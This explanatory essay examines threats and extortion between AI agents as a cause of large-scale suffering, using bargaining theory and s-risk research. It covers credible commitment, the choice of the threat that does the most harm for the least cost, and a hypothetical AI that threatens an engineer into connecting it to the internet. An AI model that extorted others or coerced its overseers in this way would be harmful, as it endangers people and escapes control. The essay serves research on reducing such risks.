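# Threats and extortion between AI agents as a cause of large-scale suffering

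## What a threat is, and when making one pays

Researchers think threats between AI agents are one way advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on a very large scale. Capable AI systems may come to bargain with one another over resources, either for the states and firms that run them or for goals of their own. One side can try to get a larger share by threatening to do what the other least wants. If the other side cares a great deal about preventing suffering, the threat may be to create suffering, and the threatener may carry it out if the other side refuses its demand. Nobody has seen this happen. The case for taking it seriously comes mostly from bargaining theory, much of it from the 1950s, and from a small group of researchers who have applied that theory to AI.

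Those researchers call a danger of this size a suffering risk, or s-risk. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from a research charity called the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. An earlier definition, from *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), required severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". An event can meet the older definition without meeting the newer one. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in ten thousand of those lived in misery, the resulting 10^21 miserable minds would plausibly meet the older definition, but their suffering might be a small share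 of the total expected in such a future.

The Center's guide sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product, as when a civilisation runs its economy on digital workers that happen to suffer, or simulates the evolution of life in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the harm intentionally, out of cruelty, for revenge or as a tactic in a conflict. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets, involve no agent. Carrying out a threat is agential even if the agent has no interest in suffering for its own sake.

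That last point explains much of the attention that threats receive. Hardly anyone wants suffering, which is a standard reason for optimism about the far future, and the Center on Long-Term Risk itself lists it among the reasons to think s-risks very improbable. Sotala and Gloor report a more precise version of the argument from Carl Shulman. Suppose that advanced civilisations use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If the two are equally potent, even a weak bias towards benevolence leaves more pleasure than suffering in total. Sotala and Gloor answer that a civilisation might create optimised suffering on purpose, to extort agents that care about reducing it. An indifferent agent has no reason to make its digital workers suffer more than the work requires, whereas a threatener may look for the act that is worst for its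 target. This gives agents without malice a motive to threaten suffering, but it doesn't show how often they would make such threats or carry them out.

### Threats, trades and extortion

Most bargaining contains a conditional refusal. A baker keeps the loaf until the customer pays, and nobody calls it a threat. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that payoffs alone do not distinguish ordinary bargaining from threats. When one agent demands money for leaving another's property alone, the two are haggling over the price of avoiding an outcome that both dislike, much as a buyer and a seller do.

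Baumann, who writes about preventing s-risks, distinguishes trade, extortion and retaliation using a default, which is roughly what each agent would have done had it simply pursued its own goals. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to push the other below the default unless it receives something, and carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to a harmful or uncooperative act. Baumann concedes that the default is vague. By his definition, a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency is technically extortion of an egoist who would otherwise have walked past, although most people have reason to want such a law.

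Philosophers have also had trouble defining threats. *Coercive Offers* discusses a test, due to Hillel Steiner, that compares three outcomes for the recipient: the normal course of events, what follows from complying and what follows from not complying. On this test, a proposal is a threat if the normal course is best and non-compliance is worst. But a robber who demands money and says he will scold anyone who refuses has surely made a threat, even though most victims would rather take the scolding than lose the money. For these victims complying is the worst outcome, so the test doesn't count the demand as a threat. A proposal can be a threat even if it is unlikely to work.

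Extortion can be identified without deciding what is normal or what anyone is entitled to. A threat is extortion if it aims at a concession and the target would be better off if the threatener knew that the target would never give in. A protection racket's threats meet this test, because people would have less to fear from the racket if it knew they would never pay. A baker who withholds bread until the customer pays is not extorting the customer, who would go without bread if the baker knew they would never pay. Applying the test still requires working out what the threatener would have done with different beliefs, which may be hard.

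Threats in the wider sense include deterrent ones, such as a warning that one will retaliate if attacked. Baumann regards retaliatory threats as comparably worrying, and a threat that is carried out harms its victims just as much when its purpose was defensive. Strictly, blackmail is narrower than extortion because it involves a threat to reveal damaging information, but many authors use the word loosely. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, covers ultimatums and deterrence, and Slate (2013) notes that his real subject was extortion or coercion in general. Sotala and Gloor likewise write of an AI that creates and mistreats minds to "blackmail" other agents.

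It matters a good deal whether a threat is only made or also executed. White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines that Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry, and that Brown stays out. Green may have wronged Brown, but nobody has beaten him up. In the same way, an AI agent that threatens to create suffering and gets what it asked for has created none. A world with many threats could contain less suffering than a world with few, if the targets in the first nearly always paid and those in the second did not. (Partial execution, to show that one is serious, is an exception, and so is any suffering that the agent creates while preparing.)

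### Alice, Bob and the button

Working out when a threat is worth making requires a way to represent what the parties want. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the version John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced when they founded game theory, the numbers also cover gambles. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* describes finding these numbers by asking whether the agent would rather have A for certain or a lottery ticket that yields B with probability p and C otherwise. Given enough consistent answers, one can choose numbers so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The agent's goals can be anything, including money, territory or the absence of suffering.

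Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, or Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
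| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Baumann gives no probabilities, but they follow from his figures. Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and let p be the probability that he pays. She gains $1,000 with probability p and loses $500 with probability 1 − p, so the threat is worth making if

1000p > 500(1 − p),

which means p > 1/3. Alice can therefore profit on average even if her targets refuse, and she presses the button, more than half of the time. At the break-even point each threat brings her nothing on balance and destroys an average of about $6,700 of somebody else's money. A practice of making threats can pay the threatener and still do far more damage than it yields.

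Paying would cost Bob $1,000 for certain. If he refuses and thinks Alice will press with probability q, he expects to lose $10,000q, so he should pay if q is above 10%. Ellsberg had called this kind of cut-off the "critical risk", and Casselman considers it Ellsberg's main contribution to the subject. In Casselman's example, the victim loses 20 by complying, 100 if he refuses and the threatener punishes him, and nothing if he refuses and the threatener does not, so the cut-off is 20%.

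All of this assumes that Bob considers only the present demand. If paying would attract more extortionists, giving in costs him more than $1,000. If the total cost were $4,000, for example, he should refuse unless he thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be carried out. This is one reason for agents to adopt a policy of refusing to pay.

### Baumann's conditions

Baumann uses three ratios to generalise from the example. He expects extortion to work well only if all three favour the threatener, but he offers this as a heuristic, without proof.

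Baumann's rule of thumb is that the threatener's potential gain, divided by its loss from carrying out the threat, should exceed 1. For Alice this ratio is $1,000/$500, or 2. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, the ratio would be 0.2, and Bob would have to pay more than five times in six for her to gain on average.

A second ratio compares what the target loses by giving in with the additional loss it suffers if it refuses and the threatener follows through. For Bob that is 1000/9000, or about 0.11, and as a rule of thumb it should be below 1. If the demand were $10, the ratio would be about 0.001, and Bob should pay if he thinks the threat has more than a 0.1% chance of being carried out. At $9,000 the ratio is 9, and he should pay only if that chance is more than 90%. Baumann's cut-off of 1 for each ratio corresponds to a critical probability of one half, for the threatener or the target.

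The last, which he calls the threat ratio, divides the harm to the target by the cost to the threatener. Here it is 10,000/500, or 20, and again it should exceed 1. This condition is harder to justify than the other two, because the utilities of different agents have no common unit. Doubling every number in Bob's utility function leaves his preferences unchanged but doubles the threat ratio. Comparing the ratio with 1 makes sense for Alice and Bob only because they value dollars equally. The condition also adds nothing when the demand is a simple transfer of money. The other two conditions require the demand to be larger than Alice's cost and smaller than half of Bob's possible loss, which is possible only if the harm is more than twice the cost. Baumann illustrates the threat ratio by supposing that the button also destroys all of Alice's own money. That threat does look hopeless, but it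 would also fail the comparison of gain with cost, since she would be risking $10,000 for $1,000.

The ratios are more useful for seeing how a change in circumstances helps one side or the other. Suppose that Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and that he is certain to use it if she uses hers. Using her button would now cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (Baumann lets Bob go into debt). Baumann calculates that the threat ratio drops from 20 to 4.4 and that Alice has five times as much to lose. She now needs Bob to pay more than 71% of the time. Bob's own critical probability barely changes, from 10% to about 9%. But if both buttons are used, they destroy $13,500, compared with $10,500 for Alice's alone. Baumann gives the Cold War as an example of counterthreats deterring extortion. Each side could have ruined the other, but demanding money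 under threat of nuclear attack would have made little sense when the victim could reply in kind.

Ordinary societies make extortion a crime, so carrying out a threat can bring punishment. A potential target can also hold wealth in forms that a threatener cannot use. If Bob had a doctorate instead of his money, and Alice's button could annul it and wipe his memory of it, she could hurt him badly but would have nothing to demand from him. Hiding or misrepresenting one's values also helps, because it makes it harder for the threatener to find the threat that hurts most.

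It is harder to work out whether a threat benefits the extortionist when more than two parties are involved. If a threat would also hurt powerful third parties who share the target's values, they may help punish the extortionist. If several extortionists threaten the same target and outbid one another, the target cannot satisfy them all, and some may carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that such "threat auctions" would escalate far, since giving in becomes less attractive as the demands increase. But this only gives the target a reason to refuse, which prevents harm only if the extortionists foresee the refusal.

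### Making a threat believable

Now suppose Alice has not bound herself in advance to press the button. If Bob refuses, pressing it will cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she won't press it if she considers only what happens from then on. Bob can foresee this, so he refuses. According to Ellsberg, the general difficulty with threats is that carrying them out is costly or irrational, so the victim has reason to doubt them.

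Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, proposed an answer in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled the essay's central idea, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Having fewer options can therefore be an advantage. If Alice could wire the button to go off automatically unless the money arrived, and could show Bob the wiring, it would no longer matter whether she would want to press it. A binding that the other party can verify or has good reason to believe in is a credible commitment.

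Ellsberg lists four ways of making a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, as with the wired button. It can put up a forfeit. For example, Alice could give a third party $600 that she loses if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button, so that pressing would cost her less than not pressing. The threatener can also make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do. Finally, it can appear irrational or actually be irrational, as in Ellsberg's example of Hitler. The last two fall short of commitment in Schelling's sense, but they may be enough, because Bob only has to believe that the chance Alice will carry out the threat is above one in ten.

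Ellsberg's lecture opens with a real case. In December 1958 a grey-haired woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that her glass contained acid and that she would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with money. The teller could see that the liquid was colourless, but he had no proof that it was acid or that she would throw it. He gave her $3,420. The possible injury was so much worse than losing the bank's cash that a modest probability of it was enough to make him comply.

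A threat is harder to make credible when it would be carried out far in the future. Baumann imagines an AI system that demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world some other way. By then it would have nothing to gain from killing him. Baumann leaves open whether the system could commit itself in a way that the engineer should believe, and adds that the threat fails if the engineer can simply destroy the system.

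### Threats as the fallback of a bargain

Alice's demand for $1,000 was arbitrary. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) offers a theory of what she could expect to get. It extends the mathematician John Nash's earlier solution to bargaining problems to situations in which threats can play a role. The parties have interests that are neither wholly opposed nor wholly shared, and they can discuss the matter and make an enforceable agreement. Each first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. Those choices determine what each side would get without a deal, and the two sides then settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback point. When both value money equally, as Alice and Bob do, they split the gains equally.

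Suppose that Alice threatens to press the button and that Bob has no threat of his own. The fallback leaves Alice with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. If they agree, they keep $20,000 between them, which is $10,500 more than in the fallback. Splitting that gain equally leaves Alice with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, so Bob pays Alice $4,750. In general, the payment is half the amount by which the harm to Bob exceeds the cost to Alice, so it is positive whenever the harm is greater than the cost. This justifies Baumann's condition on the threat ratio better than his example does.

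In Nash's theory, Alice never presses the button, because the parties always agree. The threat only affects what they agree on. This result depends on the assumptions that everyone knows the payoffs and that each side is bound by the threat it chose. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and indefinitely. They find that enforcing threats is much less problematic in this setting than in Nash's one-off setting. This is relevant to AI agents that expect to deal with each other for a long time, but whatever makes a threat enforceable also makes carrying it out a real possibility if something goes wrong.

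### The most harm for the least cost

A threatener can usually choose the size of the threat. Alice could threaten to destroy only part of Bob's money, or use a lottery to decide whether to carry out the threat. Bob will pay only if the harm, multiplied by the probability he assigns to it, exceeds the demand.

To extract $1,000, Alice therefore needs to threaten an expected harm of a little more than that, say $1,100. She could commit herself to an 11% chance of pressing the full button or, if the cost shrinks in proportion, to destroying exactly $1,100. Either way, a refusal costs her $55 on average, and the threat pays if Bob gives in more than about 5% of the time. If her button destroyed only $2,000 for the same $500, the same expected harm would cost her $275, and she would need him to give in about 22% of the time. A calculating threatener will therefore look for the available threat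 that does the most harm to the target per unit of its own cost, because it can then tolerate more refusals and build a bigger threat from the same resources.

A threatener won't necessarily make the biggest threat it can. A bigger threat gives the target more reason to give in but is also worse for the threatener to carry out, while the threat ratio stays the same, and Baumann considers the best size an open question. In Nash's theory bigger is better, because threats never have to be carried out. If there is some chance of a mistake, it makes sense to choose the smallest threat that works. That minimum grows with the demand, so an agent bargaining over a share of a galaxy would have reason to threaten harm on a comparable scale. It also grows as the threatener becomes less credible. If Bob thought there was only a 1% chance that Alice would follow through, she would have to threaten more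 than $100,000 of damage to get her $1,000.

The act that does the most harm for a given amount of resources depends on the target. Against Bob, it is whatever destroys the most dollars. Against an agent whose utility function puts heavy weight on suffering, it could well be running large numbers of minds in misery, if advanced technology makes that possible with few resources. The threatener would then be looking for the most suffering per unit of energy, a goal that hardly anyone was expected to have.

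## Whether anyone has to care about suffering

An agent can threaten to cause suffering without caring about suffering either way. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought on how people with different values might share the future, gives an example. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice didn't exist.

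The reasoning behind the example has four steps:

1. A threatener chooses a threat for its effect on the target's decision.
2. The prospect of an act affects that decision only if the target would give something up to prevent the act.
3. A threat to create suffering therefore works only on a target that would give something up to prevent suffering.
4. The threatener itself needs only the means to create suffering and something to gain from a concession.

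Two agents that don't care about suffering have no reason to threaten each other with it. A paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI with a goal that people would find worthless, wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If two of them came into conflict, each would threaten to melt down the other's paperclips or wreck its factories. Creating minds and hurting them would use up energy, and the other maximiser wouldn't give up any paperclips to prevent it.

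Step 3 needs a qualification. Strictly, nobody has to care about suffering, but the threatener has to believe that the target does. The simplest way for that belief to arise is for the target to actually care, but the threatener can also be mistaken. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the choice of threat depends on what the threatener believes about the target's utility function. If Alice wrongly believes that a paperclip maximiser cares about suffering, she may threaten it with suffering. It will refuse because it doesn't mind, and if she has bound herself to follow through, minds will suffer even though neither party cares about them. The paperclip maximiser could even have a reason to encourage her mistake, because a threat against other minds leaves its paperclips alone.

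### Caring about suffering without sharing human values

Here, an agent disvalues suffering if it would give up something else it wants so that there is less suffering in the world. It doesn't need to have sympathy or feelings. A trading program that deducts a million dollars from its score for every mind in distress would qualify.

Human values include much more than concern about suffering, such as friendship, freedom, curiosity and a liking for music. An AI might have none of these other values and still be an excellent target for threats to cause suffering. For example, an AI whose only goal was to minimise pain in fish would have a utility function that looked very strange to most people, but a threatener could put strong pressure on it by preparing to breed fish and hurt them. If an AI shared nearly every human taste but was indifferent to pain, a threatener would do better to threaten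 something it did value, such as its concert halls.

Whether anyone will threaten an agent with suffering depends on how much weight the agent gives to suffering compared with the other things it wants, and on whose suffering it counts. How closely its values resemble human values is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be threatened this way.

### Seven cases

Who has to care about suffering depends on the situation. The table covers seven situations that come up in discussions of AI and suffering.

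| Case | Who has to care about suffering | Must the concern be human-like? | How the suffering comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is an altruistic human or an aligned AI | The target | No, but it must cover minds the threatener can hurt | Executed threat |
| The targets are self-interested humans | Each target, about their own pain | No, fear for oneself is enough | Executed threat |
| The target is an AI that has learned human preferences imperfectly | The target, at least roughly | No, a distorted version may do | Executed threat |
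| An indifferent AI deals with agents who care | The other agents | No | Executed threat |
| The target is an AI that can itself suffer | The target, about its own states | No | Executed threat |
| Indifferent agents fight a war using sentient soldiers or simulations | Nobody | Does not arise | By-product |
| The threatener is spiteful | The target, unless it can suffer itself or the threatener wants suffering for its own sake | No | Executed threat, or cruelty with no demand attached |

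An altruistic human, or an AI aligned with the goals of altruistic people, cares about suffering wherever it occurs. Someone threatening such a target can create new victims instead of getting hold of people the target knows. Sotala and Gloor count this as a form of "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer, and note that simulated minds could one day outnumber all others. Threatening simulated minds works only if the target cares about them. Against someone who cared only about biological humans, the threatener would have to find actual people to hurt. Wider concern therefore gives a threatener more potential victims, but Sotala and Gloor also warn that an AI that cares only about humans might create other minds that suffer and do nothing about it.

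**Self-interested humans.** Most people fear their own pain, even if they don't care about anyone else's. Baumann gives the example of an agent who wants money but wants even more to stay alive, and who can therefore expect threats like "give me money or I'll kill you". A threat of torture works the same way. Such threats could be dreadful for the victims, particularly if technology could keep them alive indefinitely, as Sotala and Gloor imagine a future society doing to its criminals. But the number of victims can't exceed the number of targets, and there are only about eight billion people, far fewer than the 10^25 minds that a single star might support. Threats against self-interested people would reach a cosmic scale only if the population became enormous, or if the threatener could copy people who cared what happened to their copies.

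Baumann considers an AI that controls important financial resources and has learned human preferences through inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what people want from what they do. Another AI might extort it by threatening whatever violates those preferences most effectively, such as killing people. The threatener will exploit what the AI has learned, which may differ from what people want. If the AI had learned only to avoid the sound of screaming, a threatener could play it recordings and nobody would be hurt. A threatener facing an AI that treats anything resembling pain as terrible could run whichever such process was easiest to run, which would cause suffering only if that process really were painful. Mistakes in the AI's values can make threats against it either less or more harmful. Threats would probably be most harmful against an AI that has learned accurately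 how bad suffering is but hasn't learned people's reluctance to reward extortion.

An AI that is indifferent to suffering, but surrounded by agents who care about it, is in Alice's position. On its own it would have no use for suffering, but the ability to create suffering becomes valuable to it once it has to bargain with altruists. It could also be an indirect target. A threat to create suffering won't move it directly, but if it depends on an ally who cares, a threatener can threaten the ally so that the ally presses the AI to concede. Both cases require some other agent that cares about suffering. If no such agent were left, there would be no reason to make these threats, so a takeover by a single indifferent AI might carry little risk of this kind, though it would be disastrous in other ways.

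Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain evolved because it may be the simplest way to steer behaviour, and that AI systems which build other AI systems might use it for the same purpose. An AI that felt pain and tried to avoid it would be vulnerable to threats in the same way as a self-interested person, but software is easy to copy, so someone who stole one copy could run a million. Whether the original would give in to prevent that depends on whether its goals cover its copies. An AI that can suffer is not necessarily a target, because a threat to cause more suffering would not affect its decisions if the suffering occurred in a part of the system that played no role in its planning. Nobody yet knows what it takes for software to suffer, and Sotala and Gloor treat this as a central unresolved problem.

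**A war between indifferent agents.** Two paperclip maximisers that threaten each other's factories might end up fighting, and they might use soldiers that can feel. Sotala and Gloor give a reason to expect the servants of an indifferent superintelligence to have bleak lives. They cite the psychologist Fredrickson, who suggests that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing or attacking, whereas positive emotions encourage open-ended play that builds up skills and resources. A ruler that wanted obedient specialists might therefore give them only the negative emotions. Sotala and Gloor were writing about workers, but the reasoning seems to fit soldiers at least as well. They also describe an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, studies them and then deletes them. In a war, similar simulations could help one side predict the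 other. All this suffering would be incidental, even though the war began with an executed threat, because the parties had threatened only factories and neither would be trying to make the suffering as bad as possible.

A spiteful agent wants its opponent to do badly and will accept losses to make that happen. This doesn't always lead to suffering. Against a paperclip maximiser that can't feel anything, a spiteful agent would destroy paperclips. It would cause suffering only if its opponent minded suffering or could itself suffer. A sadistic agent wants suffering for its own sake, so it doesn't need a bargaining partner or a demand. Sotala and Gloor think active sadism may be fairly rare today, but they point out that many societies have enjoyed public cruelty and that plenty of people still want criminals to suffer.

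In five of these cases, the suffering depends on a target who cares about others or at least about itself, and the same is usually true of spite. A war between indifferent agents does not require anyone to care, but threats are so worrying because an agent deliberately looks for the worst thing it can do, and such a war has no agent doing that.

### Why a target that cares may be easier to press

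The argument so far covers what a threatener would threaten, but it doesn't show that an agent that cares about suffering is easier to extort than other agents. That depends on how much harm a threatener can do to each target with the same resources.

Suppose a threatener could target either a paperclip maximiser or a welfare maximiser, which wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. Each target's loss can be measured by the resources it would give up to avoid that loss. Using one unit of resources, the threatener could either destroy paperclips that the paperclip maximiser would give up one unit to keep, or create suffering that the welfare maximiser would give up twenty units to prevent.

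| | Paperclip maximiser | Welfare maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of carrying out the threat | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the target | 1 | 20 |
| Payment in Nash's theory | 0 | 9.5 |
| Demand equal to half the harm | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance of payment at which the threatener breaks even | 67% | 9% |

Under Nash's formula (half the excess of harm over cost), the threatener gets nothing from the paperclip maximiser and 9.5 units from the welfare maximiser. The last two rows drop the assumption that the parties always reach agreement. If the threatener demands half of what each target stands to lose, both targets should pay when they think the threat is more than 50% likely to be carried out. But to break even, the threatener needs two payments for every refusal from paperclip maximisers, and only one payment for every ten refusals from welfare maximisers. If it carried out all ten threats, it would do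 200 units of harm to collect 10.

This result depends entirely on the figure of twenty, and nobody knows the real figure. If happiness and suffering took the same resources to produce and the welfare maximiser weighed them equally, the harm would be one unit, just as for the paperclip maximiser. Shulman's assumption of equal potency would therefore also remove the welfare maximiser's special weakness.

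Forethought gives several reasons why a given amount of resources might be able to create more bad than it could create good. The target may hold a moral view that gives more weight to bad things than to good ones. It may think there is a limit to how good a future can be but no comparable limit to how bad, and count the good and the bad separately. Or some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things that would make up for them. In any of these cases, Forethought argues, threats could destroy most of the value of the future even if agents used only a small fraction of all resources to carry them out. If a given amount of resources could create twenty times as much bad as good, a little under 5% of all resources would be enough to cancel all the good that the rest could do.

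Another difference doesn't depend on the ratio. Paperclips have to exist before anyone can destroy them, so their owner can guard them, and the worst possible result is having no paperclips. A threatener can create suffering on its own territory with its own resources, so the welfare maximiser may be able to defend everything it owns and still be unable to prevent the outcome it ranks worst.

### Shah's case for optimism

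In a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that s-risks shouldn't be expected by default. He would be surprised if an amoral AI found it useful for humans to suffer when it could simply do without them, and he saw little reason to expect an immoral AI that wanted suffering for its own sake. He thought the most plausible way for an s-risk to happen was through conflict, including the execution of threats. Unless one's moral views make s-risks matter vastly more than human extinction, he thought, other safety research would probably do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed both more likely and easier to address by technical means.

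This fits well with the argument from the target's values. An indifferent AI has a use for threats only when it has somebody to bargain with, as in Shah's exception.

One reply was that Shah's conclusion was too strong under the older definition of an s-risk, which was still in use when the Center first published the agenda. An intergalactic civilisation that devoted 0.01% of its resources to programs that suffer, such as simulations of nature or very realistic video games, would easily count as an s-risk, even if nobody in it wanted or threatened suffering. Shah accepted the point and narrowed his claim to the largest s-risks, those that involve widespread optimisation for suffering.

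The narrower claim seems right, but it leaves open whether threats or by-products would cause more suffering in total. Suppose 0.01% of resources went to programs that suffer as a by-product. If executed threats produced a hundred times as much suffering per unit of resources, they would match that total with only 0.0001%. The factor of a hundred is invented, and the true one depends partly on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor observe that the simpler an algorithm can be and still suffer, the more often an indifferent agent will run one without meaning to. If suffering needs something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it will occur less often by accident. Suffering from threats would fall much less, because a threatener who knew about the requirement would build it in deliberately.

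### Whether concern for suffering backfires

If the target's values determine what others threaten, caring about suffering gives them a reason to threaten it. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral views may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

Partial success in aligning AI with human values may be especially risky. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that moving an AI's goals from those of a paperclip maximiser towards human values makes a "near miss" more likely, in which the designers get the goals almost right. Many near-miss AIs, it argues, would plausibly produce much more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. Even with no other agent involved, an AI told to preserve human life could keep people alive in agony because its designers forgot to mention agony.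 A near miss can also leave an AI exposed to threats, if it has learned that suffering is terrible and would give up almost anything to prevent it.

This counts somewhat against building AI that cares about suffering, but there are several reasons to doubt that indifferent AI would be safer.

People who care about suffering already exist and have resources worth extorting. Giving them an indifferent AI wouldn't conceal what they care about, and a threatener could still approach them directly. An indifferent AI that bargained for them might well ignore threats of suffering, and threateners might make fewer such threats if everyone knew it would. But the protection would then come from a known policy of ignoring threats, which an AI that cared might also be able to follow.

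An indifferent AI also lacks the main reason to avoid creating suffering as a by-product or threatening others with it. Concern about suffering isn't a complete safeguard here either. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise happiness minus suffering. Bostrom estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising space. If the superintelligence took that number literally, it might send out robots whose subroutines suffer because designing better ones would take too long. Unlike an indifferent AI, it would still treat the suffering as bad.

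Concern about suffering helps on balance if it prevents more incidental suffering than it can be expected to attract through executed threats. The expected suffering from threats is their added probability multiplied by their size. Because a threatener picks the act for its badness, the size could be so large that even a small added probability might outweigh the benefits of concern. There are no good estimates of any of these quantities, and people who work on s-risks disagree about whether concern helps on balance. One argument that it does is that agents who care and know how to deal with threats give a threatener little to gain, while those who care and don't know how will usually be too weak to be worth extorting. That seems reasonable for civilisations that mature slowly, but it is less reassuring for AI, because an AI system might come to control a great deal before its designers had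 worked out how it should respond to extortion.

Probably no one will get to choose between AI that cares about suffering and AI unrelated to human values, either. Developers want their systems to do roughly what people want, so they will try to build in something like human values whatever s-risk researchers recommend. If so, the realistic choice is between a crude version of those values and a more careful one, which could include a sensible attitude to threats. More alignment still might not always be safer, because an AI closer to human values may also take more interest in creating sentient beings, who could then be harmed through accidents or threats.

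One compromise is to give early AI systems limited tasks and leave out any detailed account of what people consider worse than death. The designers could label death and everything worse simply as "bad". A bug that reversed the system's goals would then be less likely to lead it to the worst outcomes, and a threatener who inspected it would find no special weight on suffering to exploit. However, a system that ranks torture no lower than death will take no special care to avoid torture. The compromise also looks more useful against accidents than against extortion, because it would do little to protect the system's owners from a threatener, who can find out what people fear by asking them or reading what they write.

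Researchers who focus on s-risks have mostly not concluded that people should care less. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, lists promoting concern for suffering among the ideas with substantial support in that community, along with promoting cooperation and developing safeguards against malevolent actors. Ajantaival counts narrow moral concern as a risk factor, as well as vengefulness and escalating conflict, but says there is no clear consensus on which measures are most promising. The list shows what these researchers favour, which doesn't rule out a real but smaller danger that caring about suffering exposes agents to threats. If that danger comes from agents who care having to bargain with agents who don't, promoting concern and cooperation together makes more sense than promoting concern alone.

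An effective ban on extortion would let agents care about suffering without being put at a disadvantage. Forethought, which says it has not looked into threats in depth, thinks it is not obvious that all the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that such a system would last.

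## Why capable agents might carry threats out

In Nash's theory, nobody ever carries out a threat. If Alice presses her button, she and Bob are both worse off than if he had paid or if she had never made a demand. Two careless agents might easily reach this outcome, but it is harder to see why two agents who are good at predicting each other would.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why states that take the losses from fighting into account still fight, when they could agree beforehand on roughly what the war would settle and avoid those losses. In his example, two players have $100 to divide. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, and both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

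More generally, suppose that side A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, as fractions of what is at stake. A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below p + c_B than fight. The range of deals that both prefer to war is therefore c_A + c_B wide. Fearon shows that such a range exists if there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the two sides can divide the stake finely enough. Since the range widens as the costs grow, one might expect the most destructive threats to be the least likely to be carried out.

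Fearon rejects several popular explanations of war, such as that each side expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose, because they don't explain why the parties failed to find a deal in this range. He thinks two explanations succeed. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He accepts that an indivisible stake, such as a throne, could also lead rational states to war, but he doubts that this is often the real cause, because parties can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts.

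Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this account to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Clifton assumes that they maximise expected utility and calls a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. The essay keeps Fearon's two main causes and adds miscoordination, in which agents bind themselves to incompatible demands, as in a commitment race. Fearon's account has no place for miscoordination because he assumes that agents will settle on a mutually beneficial equilibrium if there is one. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by departing alone.)

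Clifton believes this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. The informal argument starts from a theorem by Kalai and colleagues. If agents have no secrets from each other, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can draw lots together, then any outcome without waste can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must lack information, the ability to commit or a way to draw lots. If an equilibrium without waste exists and they don't reach it, they have failed to coordinate. Clifton concedes that defining conflict as waste doesn't single out the worst conflicts, so the list covers minor squabbles as well as disasters.

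### Demands that some targets refuse

Suppose a threatener has bound itself to carry out a threat if the target refuses, and would lose 1 by doing so. There is a 70% chance that the target would lose 10 and a 30% chance that it would lose only 4. The target knows which is true, but the threatener doesn't.

| Demand | Who pays | Threatener's average gain | Chance of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 4 | Every target | Just under 4 | 0% |
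| 9 | Targets that would lose 10 | 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.0 | 30% |
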